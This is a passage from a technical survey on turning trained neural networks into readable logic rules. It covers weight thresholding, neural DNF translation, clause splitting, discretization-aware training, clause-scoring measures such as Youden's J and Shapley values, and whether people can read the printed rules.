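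Gao and colleagues' program tries every cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and prints a rule from every row of weights at each one. For example, if a row has weights of 0.45 for fever, 0.35 for cough, 0.15 for headache and 0.05 for recent travel, the 21 cut-offs produce four different rules, from one that requires all four conditions to one that requires only fever. The program then computes each rule's precision, the share of cases meeting its conditions in which its conclusion also holds, and discards rules whose precision is below a set limit.

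On small logic tasks, Gao and colleagues set the limit to 1, so one counterexample was enough to discard a rule. The method solved 20 of 22 such tasks and ran out of memory on the other two. On larger knowledge bases, they lowered the limit to 0.3, which keeps a rule if the data confirm its conclusion in at least 30% of the cases it covers. They did this because a correct rule can look wrong when the data lack some true facts.

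Filtering lets each rule have its own cut-off, but the candidates from one row are always nested. In the example, no cut-off can produce "fever AND headache", because cough has a larger weight than headache. The filter also checks the rules against the data, not the network. Gao and colleagues call the surviving rules "sound", meaning that the facts support them, but such a rule may still predict things that the network doesn't.

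A third approach keeps a fixed share of the weight. Johnson, Kerce and Fekri (2025), in *GLIDR*, learn rules for knowledge graphs in which each slot of a rule has a weight for every possible relation, and the weights in a slot add up to 1. Their program ranks the relations in a slot, keeps the top ones until they hold a quarter of the weight, and joins them with OR. If the blank option, which leaves the slot out of the rule, is among the top ones, the program leaves the slot empty. When training has settled on one relation, this gives the same result as picking the largest weight. When several relations share the weight, the printed rule shows the indecision:

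niece(x, y) ← niece(x, z) AND (aunt(y, x) OR uncle(y, x)) AND brother(y, z)

The rule should cover both aunts and uncles, but its last condition requires y to be somebody's brother, so it works only for uncles. Johnson and colleagues read this as a compromise between two rules that the model had not separated.

Extraction reduced the share of queries for which the correct answer ranked first from 93.2% to 68.4% on Family, from 73.5% to 61.7% on a set of Aboriginal Australian kinship terms, and from 87.8% to 71.2% on a set of medical terms. Part of the loss may come from ties, since rules with whole-number weights give many candidates the same score and the evaluation broke ties at random. Johnson and colleagues tried several ways of extracting rules, found that none was best for every rule, and suggest searching for a good extraction for each rule separately.

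### From a neural DNF model to a logic program

Neural DNF models are the best-documented case of translation because each step is explicit. Their inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a bias, and passes the total through tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. An output above 0 counts as true. For an AND unit, the fully trained model computes the bias from the weights:

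β = max|w| − Σ|w|

An OR unit uses the same expression with the opposite sign. The weights act as gates but can be any size. A negative weight means NOT, so the designer doesn't need to enter each condition twice. The cut-off applies to the absolute value of each weight and can be anywhere from 0 to the largest absolute value.

In the version for agents, the translation has four steps:

1. Pruning. The program removes each connection in turn and leaves it out if the agent's behavior stays the same, or changes by less than a set limit. It repeats this until a full pass removes nothing.
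2. Thresholding. Weights smaller than the cut-off become 0. The others become 6 or −6, depending on their sign. A step function that outputs exactly 1 or −1 replaces tanh.
3. A second round of pruning.
4. Printing. Each AND unit becomes a clause containing the conditions with weight 6 and the negations of those with weight −6. Each OR unit lists the clauses that make it true.

The 2023 version retrains the remaining weights after the first pruning and skips the second pruning. The method uses 6 because tanh(6) is about 0.99999, so a unit with such weights is almost exactly true or false even before the step function replaces tanh.

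Baugh, Dickens and Russo prove that the resulting network and the printed program always give the same answer. Take an AND unit with n nonzero weights, each 6 or −6, so that its bias is 6 − 6n. Every literal that holds adds 6 to the total and every literal that fails subtracts 6. If m literals fail, the total is

6(n − m) − 6m + 6 − 6n = 6 − 12m

The total for an AND unit is 6 when every literal holds and −6 or less when any literal fails, so the unit computes AND. For an OR unit with t true inputs, the total is 12t − 6, which is positive exactly when at least one input is true. Each unit outputs exactly 1 or −1, so the next layer receives the inputs that the proof requires. The translation also works in reverse, so people can edit a program and load it back into a network.

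The proof starts from weights that are already 0, 6 or −6, so it shows only that the printed program is faithful to the thresholded network. It would still hold if random weights had replaced the trained ones before thresholding. Whether the program also agrees with the trained network has to be tested by experiment.

### What thresholding did to trained models

The 2023 experiments used bird photographs that people had annotated with attributes such as bill colour. Baugh and colleagues gave the network only the attributes, after cleaning the data so that all birds of a species had the same description. The task was then easy enough for an ordinary neural network and a decision tree to score 100% on every version. The table gives the average Jaccard score, which is 1 for an example if the model predicts only the correct species and lower if it also predicts others.

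| Number of species | Trained | Pruned | Retrained | Thresholded | Printed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.933 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.641 | 0.636 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.978 | 0.630 | 0.632 |
| 200 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.948 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

Nearly all the loss in score occurs at thresholding. The printed rules score almost the same as the thresholded network, as expected from the proof. The cut-off was the one that scored best on the validation data, so no value in the sweep worked well with 200 species. Baugh and colleagues attribute the failure to the requirement that exactly one species be true, which becomes harder to preserve as the number of species grows.

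In the study of agents, an agent in a corridor with doors chooses an action when the OR unit for that action is true. One such unit had weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33 on three clauses, which gave it a bias of 2.05. In one situation the clauses had the values −0.51, 0.92 and −0.78, so only the second was true. The weighted sum plus the bias was about −1.3, and the agent did not choose the action. Thresholding set all three weights to 6, which made the second clause as important as the third. The total rose to 6, so the unit switched on and the agent chose two actions at once.

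Thresholding also changed how agents played blackjack. Their preferred move differed from a standard reference strategy in 20.7% of game states before thresholding and 27.9% after, and the share of games they won fell from 42.2% to 40.8%.

### One unit can hold several clauses

Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, trace part of the problem to units that no single clause can describe. Consider an AND unit with inputs a, b, c and d and weights 6, 2, 2 and 2. Its bias is 6 − 12 = −6, so its total is

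6a + 2b + 2c + 2d − 6

If a is false, the total is at most −6 + 6 − 6 = −6. If a is true, the 6 and the −6 cancel, leaving 2(b + c + d), which is positive when at least two of the three are true. The unit therefore computes "a and at least two of b, c and d".

Thresholding can produce only two nonempty clauses, however finely the cut-off is varied. A cut-off below 2 gives "a AND b AND c AND d", which misses three of the four input combinations that switch the unit on. A cut-off between 2 and 6 gives "a" alone, which accepts all four but also accepts four that leave the unit off.

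Each failed literal lowers the total by twice the size of its weight, so under the bias formula the total equals the largest weight minus twice the combined weight of the failed literals. The unit is therefore true exactly when that combined weight is less than half the largest weight. In the example, half the largest weight is 3, so the unit stays true if one literal of weight 2 fails, but not if two do.

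The repair makes use of this limit. For each AND unit, a program looks for every set of literals whose combined weight is below half the largest weight, and keeps only the sets that can't take in another literal. Each remaining set gives one clause, which contains all the literals outside the set. Here the sets are {b}, {c} and {d}, and the clauses are

(a AND c AND d) OR (a AND b AND d) OR (a AND b AND c)

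This matches the original unit on all 16 input combinations. Baugh and colleagues prove that such a split always exists for inputs of exactly 1 and −1. The new units then replace the original unit, each connected to the OR layer with the weight the original had. If an OR unit uses the negation of the original unit, the program splits that negation instead.

A single unit in a product network can also hold several clauses. In an earlier example, a true clause with twelve leftover gates of 0.06 fell below 0.5 when all twelve literals were false, but not when only eleven were. For yes-or-no inputs, that unit computes "the printed clause and at least one of the twelve literals". Changing the cut-off would not recover this formula either, but splitting the clause into twelve, one for each literal, would.

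Baugh and colleagues compared thresholding with splitting on ten data sets. The scores are F1, averaged over repeated runs.

| Data set | Trained network | Drop after thresholding | Drop after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONK | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Breast cancer | 0.718 | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| Mushroom | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.029 |
| Diabetes survey | 0.882 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Car evaluation | 0.963 | 0.122 | 0.027 |
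| Forest cover type | 0.859 | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| Flower development genes | 1.000 | 0.085 | 0.007 |
| Budding yeast genes | 1.000 | 0.159 | 0.007 |
| Fission yeast genes | 1.000 | 0.141 | 0.013 |
| Mammalian cell cycle genes | 1.000 | 0.045 | 0.005 |

The average drop fell from 0.106 to 0.016, and splitting did better on every data set except forest cover type. The rows for breast cancer and forest cover type should be read with caution because they don't match scores given elsewhere in the same paper. In those scores, the final rules for breast cancer reach 0.765, which is higher than the network, and those for forest cover type are 0.036 below it. Both data sets contain measurements that the model has to turn into yes-or-no conditions during training, so the inputs to the AND layer can be fractional and the proof no longer applies.

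The yeast data show why splitting can matter so much. They come from models of gene regulation whose rules are known, and several of the extracted rules require a minimum number of conditions to hold. One budding yeast gene switches on when at least two of three conditions hold, which takes three alternative clauses to express. The rule for another requires at least four of five conditions, which takes five clauses.

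Splitting can produce many clauses. A unit with one weight of 6 and ten of 0.5 still holds when up to five of the ten inputs with weight 0.5 fail, so its split has 252 clauses. The running time also grows exponentially with the number of inputs a unit uses, and Baugh and colleagues set a limit of three minutes. Pruning helps by reducing the number of inputs beforehand.

The method does not split units in the OR layer, because their inputs are fractional values from the AND units. In one example from Baugh and colleagues, an OR unit has weights of 3.43 and 1.28 and a bias of 1.28. Inputs of −0.52 and 0.54 give a total of about 0.19, so the unit is true. Rounding the inputs to −1 and 1 changes the total to −0.87 and makes the unit false, even though its weights have not changed. Baugh and colleagues also tried splitting OR units, but plain thresholding worked better. Repaired rules are much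 closer to the network, but the method therefore cannot guarantee that they match the model as a whole.

### Training that prepares for rounding

Repair would be unnecessary if training produced weights that could be rounded without changing the model's outputs. The agent version of the neural DNF model adds a penalty proportional to |w| × |6 − |w|| for each OR weight, which is zero only when the weight is 0, 6 or −6. A second penalty pushes the AND units' outputs towards 1 or −1. Training also introduces the logical biases gradually, by multiplying each by a factor that rises from 0.1 to 1.

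Such measures can damage the model. In the corridor with doors, the penalties made training less reliable, and 6 of 32 agents never learned to reach the end within the step limit. But 25 of the other 26 could be translated into programs that reached it in the fewest possible steps. The 2023 paper describes a worse case, in which the model had to assign up to 22 labels to reports about the space shuttle. Its F1 score rose to about 0.45 early in training, collapsed once the factor on the biases passed 0.5, and finished at 0.094, compared with 0.545 for an ordinary network. The printed rules also scored 0.094, so the performance was lost during training, before rounding.

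Yousefi and colleagues train a logic gate network so that at every step it resembles the final, rounded network. A unit has a score for each of the 16 operations. At each step the program adds Gumbel noise to the scores and runs the unit with only the highest-scoring operation. Since this choice has no useful gradient, the program calculates the gradient as if the unit had used an average of all 16 operations, with weights based on the noisy scores. This is a form of the straight-through estimation that Leandro applied to Łukasiewicz networks.

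They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 12 layers of 256,000 units. Compared with standard training, it reduced the discretization gap by 98%. The share of units that were still about as undecided as untrained ones fell from 49.81% to zero. Each training step took about 5% longer, but the network needed far fewer steps and matched the standard network's best rounded accuracy 4.5 times sooner. The gap also stayed small as they added layers, unlike in standard networks.

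Yousefi and colleagues also ran a version with noise but without the forced choice of one operation, and this narrowed the gap. Forcing the choice narrowed it further but slightly slowed training. The result also depends on the temperature used to calculate the gradient.

| Temperature | Best test accuracy | Training steps to come within 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56.6% | 602,000 |
| 0.25 | 57.3% | 440,000 |
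| 1 | 57.8% | 918,000 |
| 2 | 49.0% | 1,342,000 |

Their explanation is that noise favors flat solutions, where small changes to the scores barely affect the loss, so rounding the scores should do less harm. They support this with an approximation in which noise at temperature τ adds a penalty on the curvature of the loss, with a strength proportional to 1/τ². The experiments are better evidence for the method than this theory, because the approximation has an error of order 1/τ³ and so is least reliable at low temperatures, including the 0.25 at which training was fastest.

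Noise does not always narrow the gap. In Kim's experiments, it widened the final gap at the highest temperature. The final gap of under 0.1 percentage points in LILogic Net also suggests that noise is not always necessary if training runs long enough for the units to settle.

Another option, progressive freezing, spreads the rounding over training. The program fixes a few gates at 0 or 1, continues to train the others so that they can compensate, and repeats this until no soft gates remain. In the earlier network, two clauses had clause gates of 0.3, and both clauses were true for a patient with flu. The soft output was 0.51, but rounding both gates at once gave an empty rule. If the program freezes only one gate at 0, the output for that patient drops to 0.3. This increases the error, so further training raises the remaining gate. Once that gate passes 0.5, the printed rule contains its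 clause and predicts flu.

The retraining step in the bird experiments is a single round of this, with the pruned weights frozen at 0. It raised the score from 0.967 to 0.978 with 100 species but lowered it from 0.967 to 0.948 with 200. The order of freezing also matters, because later training can't correct a gate that was frozen at the wrong value. Gerlach found only a weak link between a gate's uncertainty and the harm done by rounding it, so freezing the most confident gates first may not be the safest order. Rounding each gate on trial and measuring the change in loss would give a safer one, but this takes far more computation in a large network. The random binarization that Wang and colleagues used for the MLLP avoids the problem of order, because it rounds weights only temporarily and lets training revise them later.

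## What a class-discrimination score measures

After rounding and repair, a reader still needs to know which clauses of the rule matter, so many rule learners attach a number to each clause. Phua's Neural Rule Inducer produces two numbers, and a clause can score high on one and low on the other. The clause gate determines whether the program prints the clause, and the class-discrimination score compares how often the clause is true on positive and on negative examples.

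### One network for many data sets

The networks in the earlier sections have to be trained from scratch on every data set, because each gate belongs to a particular condition, such as "cough". Phua instead trained one network on random logical formulas and applied it to new data without further training. This is possible because the network receives 18 numbers for each literal instead of the condition's name. These numbers include the shares of positive and of negative examples in which the literal is true, and how strongly the literal varies with the others.

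Each training problem had 6 to 12 variables and 24 to 48 examples. A program drew a random DNF with up to six clauses of up to four literals, set the variables by coin flips and used the DNF to label the examples. It also added three misleading variables, whose correlation with the label reversed halfway through the examples. Training took about two and a half minutes on one graphics card, according to the public model card, *Neural Rule Inducer (NRI)* (Phua, 2026).

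For a new data set, the network computes all the gates for eight clause slots at once, and the gated formula from the first section turns them into predictions. The printed rule contains every clause whose clause gate is at least 0.5.

This cut-off removes few clauses: in an experiment on the training objective, the full model kept 7.3 of its eight on average. The objective may be partly why. Early versions used only a few slots, so Phua added penalties for slots whose gates were higher or lower on average than the others. The penalties reduced the variance in slot use from 0.35 to 0.003, but they also make the clause gate a weaker sign of a clause's quality.

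### The score and its older relatives

The class-discrimination score of clause k is

d_k = (average of C_k over positive examples) − (average of C_k over negative examples)

When a clause is either true or false for each example, the first average is its true-positive rate, the share of positives it covers, and the second is its false-positive rate, the share of negatives it covers. Statisticians call the difference Youden's J and use it to summarise how well a medical test separates sick people from healthy ones. The score is 1 when the clause covers every positive and no negative, and 0 when it covers the same share of both groups.

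The score is also closely related to weighted relative accuracy, a standard measure in rule learning. For a clause C, this is

WRAcc = P(C) × (P(+ given C) − P(+))

Multiplying out gives P(C and +) − P(+)P(C). Since P(C) is the sum of P(C and +) and P(C and −), this equals P(−)P(C and +) − P(+)P(C and −), and so

WRAcc = P(+) × P(−) × d_k

The factor P(+)P(−) is the same for every clause in a data set, so the two measures rank the clauses in the same order.

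For a clause with only one literal, d_k is the difference between two of the 18 numbers that the network receives. These numbers are not enough on their own. For example, a patient might be positive when exactly one of two conditions, a and b, holds. If the conditions are independent and each holds for half of patients, each is equally common among positives and negatives and scores 0. But the correct clauses, "a AND NOT b" and "b AND NOT a", each score 0.5. Phua's network therefore also uses information about which examples each literal covers.

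### Broad, narrow and duplicate clauses

The table compares three scores on a data set with 100 positives and 100 negatives. Precision is the share of covered examples that are positive. Information gain, as defined in the rule learner RIPPER, is the number of positives covered times the increase in the base-2 logarithm of precision over a starting clause, which here is true for every example.

| Clause | Positives covered | Negatives covered | d_k | Precision | Information gain |
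|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 90 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 42 |
| Copy of the broad clause | 90 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 42 |
| Narrow, never wrong | 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10 |
| True for one positive | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1 |
| True for everyone | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The broad clause has a much higher d_k than the narrow one, although it is wrong about 40 people and the narrow clause is wrong about nobody. If the narrow clause covers exactly the ten positives that the broad one misses, a filter that kept only the clause with the highest d_k would lose all ten.

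Precision ranks the narrow clause first, but it gives the same score to a clause that is true for only one patient, which may be a coincidence. Gao and colleagues filter by precision, and on larger knowledge bases they address this problem by printing beside each rule how many cases meet its conditions and in how many of those the conclusion also holds.

Correct clauses can score low because there are many of them. If K correct clauses each cover an equal and separate share of the positives, and no negatives, each scores 1/K. With four such clauses, each scores 0.25, half the score of the broad clause, and with eight, each scores 0.125. A fixed minimum score would therefore be stricter on complicated rules than on simple ones.

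The copy scores as high as the original because d_k is computed for each clause separately. Older rule learners avoid this by building the rule in sequence. RapidMiner's *Rule Induction*, the documentation of a program similar to RIPPER, describes adding conditions to a rule until it makes no mistakes, pruning it, and continuing with further rules until no positives remain. The same approach would work for d_k if, after choosing the broad clause, a program deleted the 90 positives that clause covers and rescored the other clauses. The narrow clause would then cover all ten remaining positives and score 1, while the copy would cover none of them and score −0.4.

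Since d_k uses rates within each class, it ignores how common the classes are. Suppose ten of 1,000 people have flu, and a clause covers nine of them and 99 of the other 990. The clause scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but only one in 12 of the people it covers has flu. Used to predict flu, it would be right for 90% of the 1,000 people, compared with 99% for a rule that never predicts flu.

### Fractional gates and small samples

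Phua computes d_k from the soft value of the clause, so the score also depends on the gate values. Suppose "fever AND cough" is true for every flu patient, and every other patient lacks exactly one of the two. The printed clause scores 1. But if both literal gates are 0.7, the soft clause is 1 for flu patients and 0.3 for the rest, so d_k is 0.7. Two leftover gates of 0.2, on unrelated literals that are each false for half of the patients, would multiply both averages by 0.81 and reduce the score to 0.57.

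A leftover gate can also raise the score. If everyone at a clinic has a fever and only the flu patients cough, the printed clause "fever" scores 0. With a leftover gate of 0.4 on "cough", the soft clause is 1 for flu patients and 0.6 for the others, so it scores 0.4. The soft score therefore includes information that is missing from the printed clause.

Small samples add a good deal of noise. The standard error of d_k for a true-or-false clause is

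√(p₊(1 − p₊)/n₊ + p₋(1 − p₋)/n₋)

where p₊ and p₋ are the shares of positives and negatives covered, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of each. With 12 examples per class, the size of the smallest training problems, it reaches 0.2 when the clause covers half of each class. If a data set that small had 12 irrelevant variables, the best of their 24 literals would typically score about 0.4 by luck. The program also calculates the score from the same examples that the network used to choose the clause, which favors lucky clauses further.

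Wrong labels do less damage to the ranking. If every label has the same chance of being flipped, every clause's expected score shrinks by the same factor, which is 0.4 when the classes are the same size and 30% of the labels are flipped. The scores become harder to tell apart, but the order of their expected values stays the same. This may help explain why Phua's network, which uses averages of this kind, is robust to wrong labels. With 30% label noise, its accuracy fell from 92.3% to 87.4%, while RIPPER's fell from 98.4% to 70.3% and a decision tree's from 100% to 69.9%.

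### A comparison with the labels

The formula for d_k uses the labels and the clause values, but not the clause gate or the network's output. A clause with a gate of 0.05 therefore gets the same score as an identical clause with a gate of 0.95, even though the first has far less effect on the network's output. A high score is not evidence that the clause explains the network's decisions.

The second section's example of a clinic with 100 patients shows the difference. Fifty patients have flu, but the model predicts flu only for patients with both a fever and a cough, because the other clause has a clause gate of 0.4.

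| Clause | d_k against the true labels | d_k against the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| fever AND cough | 40/50 − 0/50 = 0.80 | 40/40 − 0/60 = 1.00 |
| fever AND NOT vaccinated | 30/50 − 0/50 = 0.60 | 20/40 − 10/60 = 0.33 |

Both clauses score well against the true labels, and neither covers a patient without flu, so someone selecting clauses by d_k would probably keep both and get the accurate but unfaithful two-clause rule. The last column uses the same formula with the model's answers in place of the labels. There, "fever AND cough" scores 1, so it alone reproduces the model's answers on all 100 patients. This version needs no extra data and suits a reader who wants to understand the model.

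A high score also doesn't show that a clause belongs to the rule that generated the data. In one of Phua's tests, a variable that correlates with the label but isn't part of the rule can score 0.8.

### Recovering the true rule

Phua tried keeping only the clauses with the highest d_k. This improved exact recovery on synthetic data but did not improve accuracy on real data sets, so the released method does not use it by default.

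Both results make sense if the filter mainly removes surplus clauses. Suppose the true rule is a single clause with three literals, and the network prints it with an unrelated clause of four literals. On random inputs, the surplus clause is true one time in 16, and the true rule is false in seven-eighths of those cases. The printed rule is therefore wrong on only 5.5% of inputs, but it doesn't count as an exact recovery. Deleting the surplus clause raises accuracy slightly and makes the recovery exact. On real data there is usually no short true rule to recover, and a filter may delete useful narrow clauses along with the surplus ones.

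Phua measured exact recovery on 2,000 randomly generated rules of each size over 12 variables. For rules with one clause, recovery was 99.5% with one literal, 91.5% with two and 81.7% with three. For rules with four clauses, it was 34.2% with one literal per clause and 24.0% with three. Accuracy stayed between 85% and 100% throughout.

Rules with several clauses can be expected to produce high accuracy with low recovery. For example, a rule might have four clauses of three literals each, with no variable used twice. A learner that misses one clause is wrong only when that clause is true and the other three are false. This happens on 1/8 × (7/8)³, or 8.4%, of inputs, so the learned rule is 91.6% accurate even though a quarter of the original rule is missing.

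The same example shows that d_k helps little with long rules. Each true clause has an expected score of 0.30, and dropping one literal lowers it to 0.26. With 48 examples, the standard error of the difference is about 0.09, so the shortened clause would score higher than the true one in roughly a third of samples.

When a rule has four clauses of one literal each, the difficulty may come from the data as much as from the network. Such a rule is false for only one input in 16, so always answering "yes" is right 94% of the time. If the test problems were as large as the training problems, even the largest would contain about three negative examples. A learner can rule out a literal if it is true in a negative example, but an unrelated literal has a one-in-eight chance of being false in all three. Sixteen of the 24 literals are unrelated to the rule, so about two of them would remain alongside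 the four correct ones. Their expected d_k would be 0.50, against 0.53 for the correct literals, so no learner could reliably recover the rule from so few negatives.

Phua instead attributes the results to the need to discover several independent patterns at once. Both explanations could be true, and testing with more examples would help distinguish them.

### Accuracy on real data

On 14 public data sets, the Neural Rule Inducer averaged 69.7% accuracy without retraining. The best baseline averaged 82.7%. It was an Explainable Boosting Machine, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. This baseline was trained anew on each data set, so Phua did not find the gap surprising.

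The averages hide some very weak results. On eight of the data sets, LightGBM, another baseline, had the same accuracy in every run. That accuracy equalled the share of examples in the most common class, so LightGBM had given every example the same answer. A model could get the same scores on these data sets without learning anything.

| Data set | Most common answer | Neural Rule Inducer | Best baseline |
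|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 65.5% | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| Votes in Congress | 61.4% | 88.3% | 92.9% |
| Credit approval | 55.5% | 71.5% | 83.1% |
| Diabetes | 65.1% | 68.0% | 67.4% |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 64.1% | 62.8% | 69.2% |
| German credit | 70.0% | 59.8% | 70.0% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 65.3% | 56.6% | 70.2% |
| Hepatitis | 79.4% | 55.9% | 81.2% |

The inducer did clearly better than always giving the most common answer on three of these data sets, slightly better on diabetes and worse on the other four. Diabetes was the only data set of the 14 on which it beat every baseline, but its rule there was only three points better than predicting that nobody has the disease.

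The paper and the model card give different figures for how much data the inducer received. According to the paper, the inducer derived each rule from about 20% of the examples and was tested on the rest. The card gives about 4% for the published results and 20% for a later test of the released model, which averaged 75.6%. LightGBM's behavior supports the card. At its default settings, LightGBM can't split a group of fewer than 40 examples, and 4% of each of these eight data sets is 40 examples or fewer. For diabetes, 4% is about 31 patients, while 20% is more than 150, which LightGBM could have split.

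With 31 patients, the standard error of d_k can reach almost 0.2. Noisy scores may therefore be part of the reason the filter did not improve accuracy on real data.

### Does the printed rule match the soft one?

Phua reports accuracy and exact recovery, but not how often the soft rule and the printed rule give the same answer. The paper also sets a cut-off of 0.5 for clause gates but none for literal gates. *Neural Rule Inducer (NRI)* limits each clause to four literals. If a program enforces this limit by keeping the four literals with the highest gates, it may drop others that a cut-off of 0.5 would have kept. The printed clause would then be true for more patients than the thresholded one.

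One part of the training objective encourages the thresholded rules to agree with the network. For each positive example, the program flips the literals whose gates are below a threshold, recomputes the soft output and adds a penalty if the output has changed. This discourages leftover gates that can cancel a true clause. But the penalty applies only to positive examples, and it does not stop a kept gate from staying at 0.6. It also can't replace measuring agreement after training, because training may leave some of the penalty in place if that improves predictions.

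Baugh and colleagues (2023) reported scores before and after thresholding on noise-free data generated from known rules. The average Jaccard score fell from 1.000 to 0.981 with three classes, and from 0.995 after training to 0.227 with 25 classes. Since each example's score can fall by at most 1, the 25-class model must have changed its answer on more than three-quarters of the examples. Two models that did not have to choose exactly one class kept scores of 0.995 and 0.987. The Neural Rule Inducer makes yes-or-no decisions, so its score may fall as little as theirs did, but we can't tell from its accuracy alone.

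### Confidences that come from the weights

The confidence scores that Neural-LP and DRUM compute for their rules describe the network but can mislead readers about the subject matter. In Neural-LP, a chain's confidence is the product of one weight per step, so a wrong chain can score highly because it shares a step with a correct one.

For example, a man is someone's uncle if he is the brother of their parent or the husband of their aunt. Suppose the weights at the first step are 0.6 for "brother of" and 0.4 for "husband of", and the weights at the second step are 0.6 for "parent of" and 0.4 for "aunt of".

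| Rule for "x is the uncle of y" | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| x is the brother of a parent of y | 0.36 | yes |
| x is the brother of an aunt of y | 0.24 | no, x may be y's father |
| x is the husband of a parent of y | 0.24 | no, x is y's father or stepfather |
| x is the husband of an aunt of y | 0.16 | yes |

Both wrong rules outrank a correct one. Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) proved in *DRUM* that this kind of scoring can't avoid the problem. Replacing any relation in a full-length rule with the one that has the largest weight at that step never lowers the product. Here, replacing "husband" with "brother" raises the confidence from 0.16 to 0.24, and replacing "aunt" with "parent" then raises it to 0.36. So if a model learns two good rules that don't share a relation at any step, it must also give at least one mixed rule a confidence as high as that of the weaker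 good rule.

DRUM avoids this by adding up several products. One submodel can learn "brother, then parent" while another learns "husband, then aunt", without creating the mixtures. Sadeghian and colleagues proved that with enough submodels DRUM can represent any set of rules with any confidences, but training may not find them.

They also asked two computer science students to mark the first rule that looked wrong in each system's ranked list. The students did not know which system had produced which list. For "father", Neural-LP had two correct rules before the first error and DRUM had five. For "sister", the counts were three and ten, and for "uncle", both systems had six. One of Neural-LP's top three rules for "son" was that a person's brother is also that person's son.

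The inflated confidences still describe the network accurately. If the prediction threshold is 0.2, the network in the example does predict that a mother's husband is her child's uncle, and the Oxford group's soundness theorem covers the printed rule. That rule should be shown to someone looking for faults in the network, but not to someone who wants to learn about families. The reverse can happen with d_k, where a clause can describe the data well but have no effect on the network's answers.

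### Removing a clause

Another way to score a clause is to delete it and measure how the rule's accuracy changes. In the data set with 100 positives and 100 negatives, suppose the narrow clause covers the ten positives that the broad clause misses. A rule made of the broad clause, its copy and the narrow clause then has an accuracy of 80%. Deleting the narrow clause lowers accuracy by five percentage points. Deleting the broad clause has no effect as long as its copy remains, but deleting both the broad clause and its copy lowers accuracy by 25 points.

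The Shapley value, from game theory, handles such overlaps by averaging how much adding a clause to the rule changes the score, over every order in which the clauses could be added. The broad clause adds 25 points if it comes before its copy and nothing if it comes after, so each gets 12.5.

| Clause | d_k | Accuracy lost by removing it | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.50 | 0 | 0.125 |
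| Copy of the broad clause | 0.50 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Narrow, never wrong | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

*From MLPs to Logic* (Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, 2026) applies both methods to rules for diagnosing breast cancer. The authors fitted a decision tree to a trained network's outputs, turned the tree into 14 rules and combined these with the product versions of AND and OR. The full set of rules had an accuracy of 0.889. They then deleted each rule, pair of rules and triple of rules in 469 separate experiments. They also tried a score that takes less computation, which sums the importance in the decision tree of the features a rule mentions.

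| Rule | Feature-importance score | Accuracy without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 3 | 0.867 | 0.362 |
| Rule 13 | 0.070 | 0.655 |
| Rule 10 | 0.128 | 0.888 |
| Rule 14 | 0.005 | 0.894 |
| Rule 7 | 0.899 | 0.906 |

The class-discrimination score takes little compute, but it would have been a poor guide to which rules to delete. Accuracy falls sharply without rule 13, although that rule has one of the lowest scores. Deleting rule 7 improves accuracy, even though it shares the highest score. Deleting rules 5, 7 and 14 together raised accuracy to 0.92. That gain amounts to few cases, since the data set has only 569, and the best of 469 results will look good partly by chance.

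Selecting by Shapley value left four rules (3, 10, 11 and 13), and accuracy was again 0.92. Rule 10 was among them, although deleting it from the full set had changed almost nothing. Overlap with other rules could explain this, as with the copied clause. The two measures also differ because Alsowail and colleagues calculated Shapley values from the rules' output, so a rule gets a high value for changing predictions, whether or not the changes are correct.

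Neither measure involves the original network. Alsowail and colleagues list the decision tree's fidelity to the network among their measures but give no figure for it in their results. The accuracies allow only a rough estimate. The network was right in 94% of cases and the full set of rules in 89%, so on a yes-or-no diagnosis the two disagreed in at least 5% of cases and at most 17%.

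## Whether people can read and use the rules

Even a faithful rule with well-chosen clauses explains nothing to a person who can't follow it. The best test of readability is whether a reader can predict the rule's answer for a new case, find a mistake in the rule, and change it to get a different answer. For example, a doctor who understands the flu rule can predict "flu" for an unvaccinated patient with a fever, notice that the rule leaves out chills, and add a clause for patients with chills and body aches.

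### Easy to apply or easy to believe

Many researchers measure comprehensibility as Zhou does, by counting rules and conditions instead of testing readers. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim doubt that shorter rules are always easier to interpret. They quote Pazzani's complaint from 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible.

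They also distinguish three properties that are often all called "interpretability". One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. It is more justifiable if it conflicts less with what the user already knows. It is plausible if the user is likely to accept it as an explanation.

Anyone can apply the rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days, but it conflicts with what people know about weather. The rule that tomorrow will be about as warm as today fits experience, but few people would accept it as the explanation of a forecast. A rule that gives everyone the same answer is even shorter and impossible to misapply.

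These definitions involve a person and a rule but not the network the rule came from. A doctor can therefore find a rule easy to apply and convincing even if the network decides in some other way.

### The rules that Phua's network printed

Phua gives example rules for most of the data sets used to test the Neural Rule Inducer. Several of these rules are longer than they need to be.

| Data set | Printed rule | Equivalent rule |
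|---|---|---|
| Cars, "unacceptable" | (two persons AND low safety) OR (two persons AND NOT high safety) OR (two persons) | two persons |
| German credit | (no checking account AND NOT buying a domestic appliance AND NOT employed 1–4 years AND NOT "no known property") OR (no checking account AND NOT employed 1–4 years) OR (no checking account AND NOT buying a domestic appliance AND NOT employed 1–4 years) | no checking account AND NOT employed 1–4 years |
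| Ionosphere | (a01 AND a21 AND a25 AND a33) OR (a01 AND a21 AND a25) | a01 AND a21 AND a25 |
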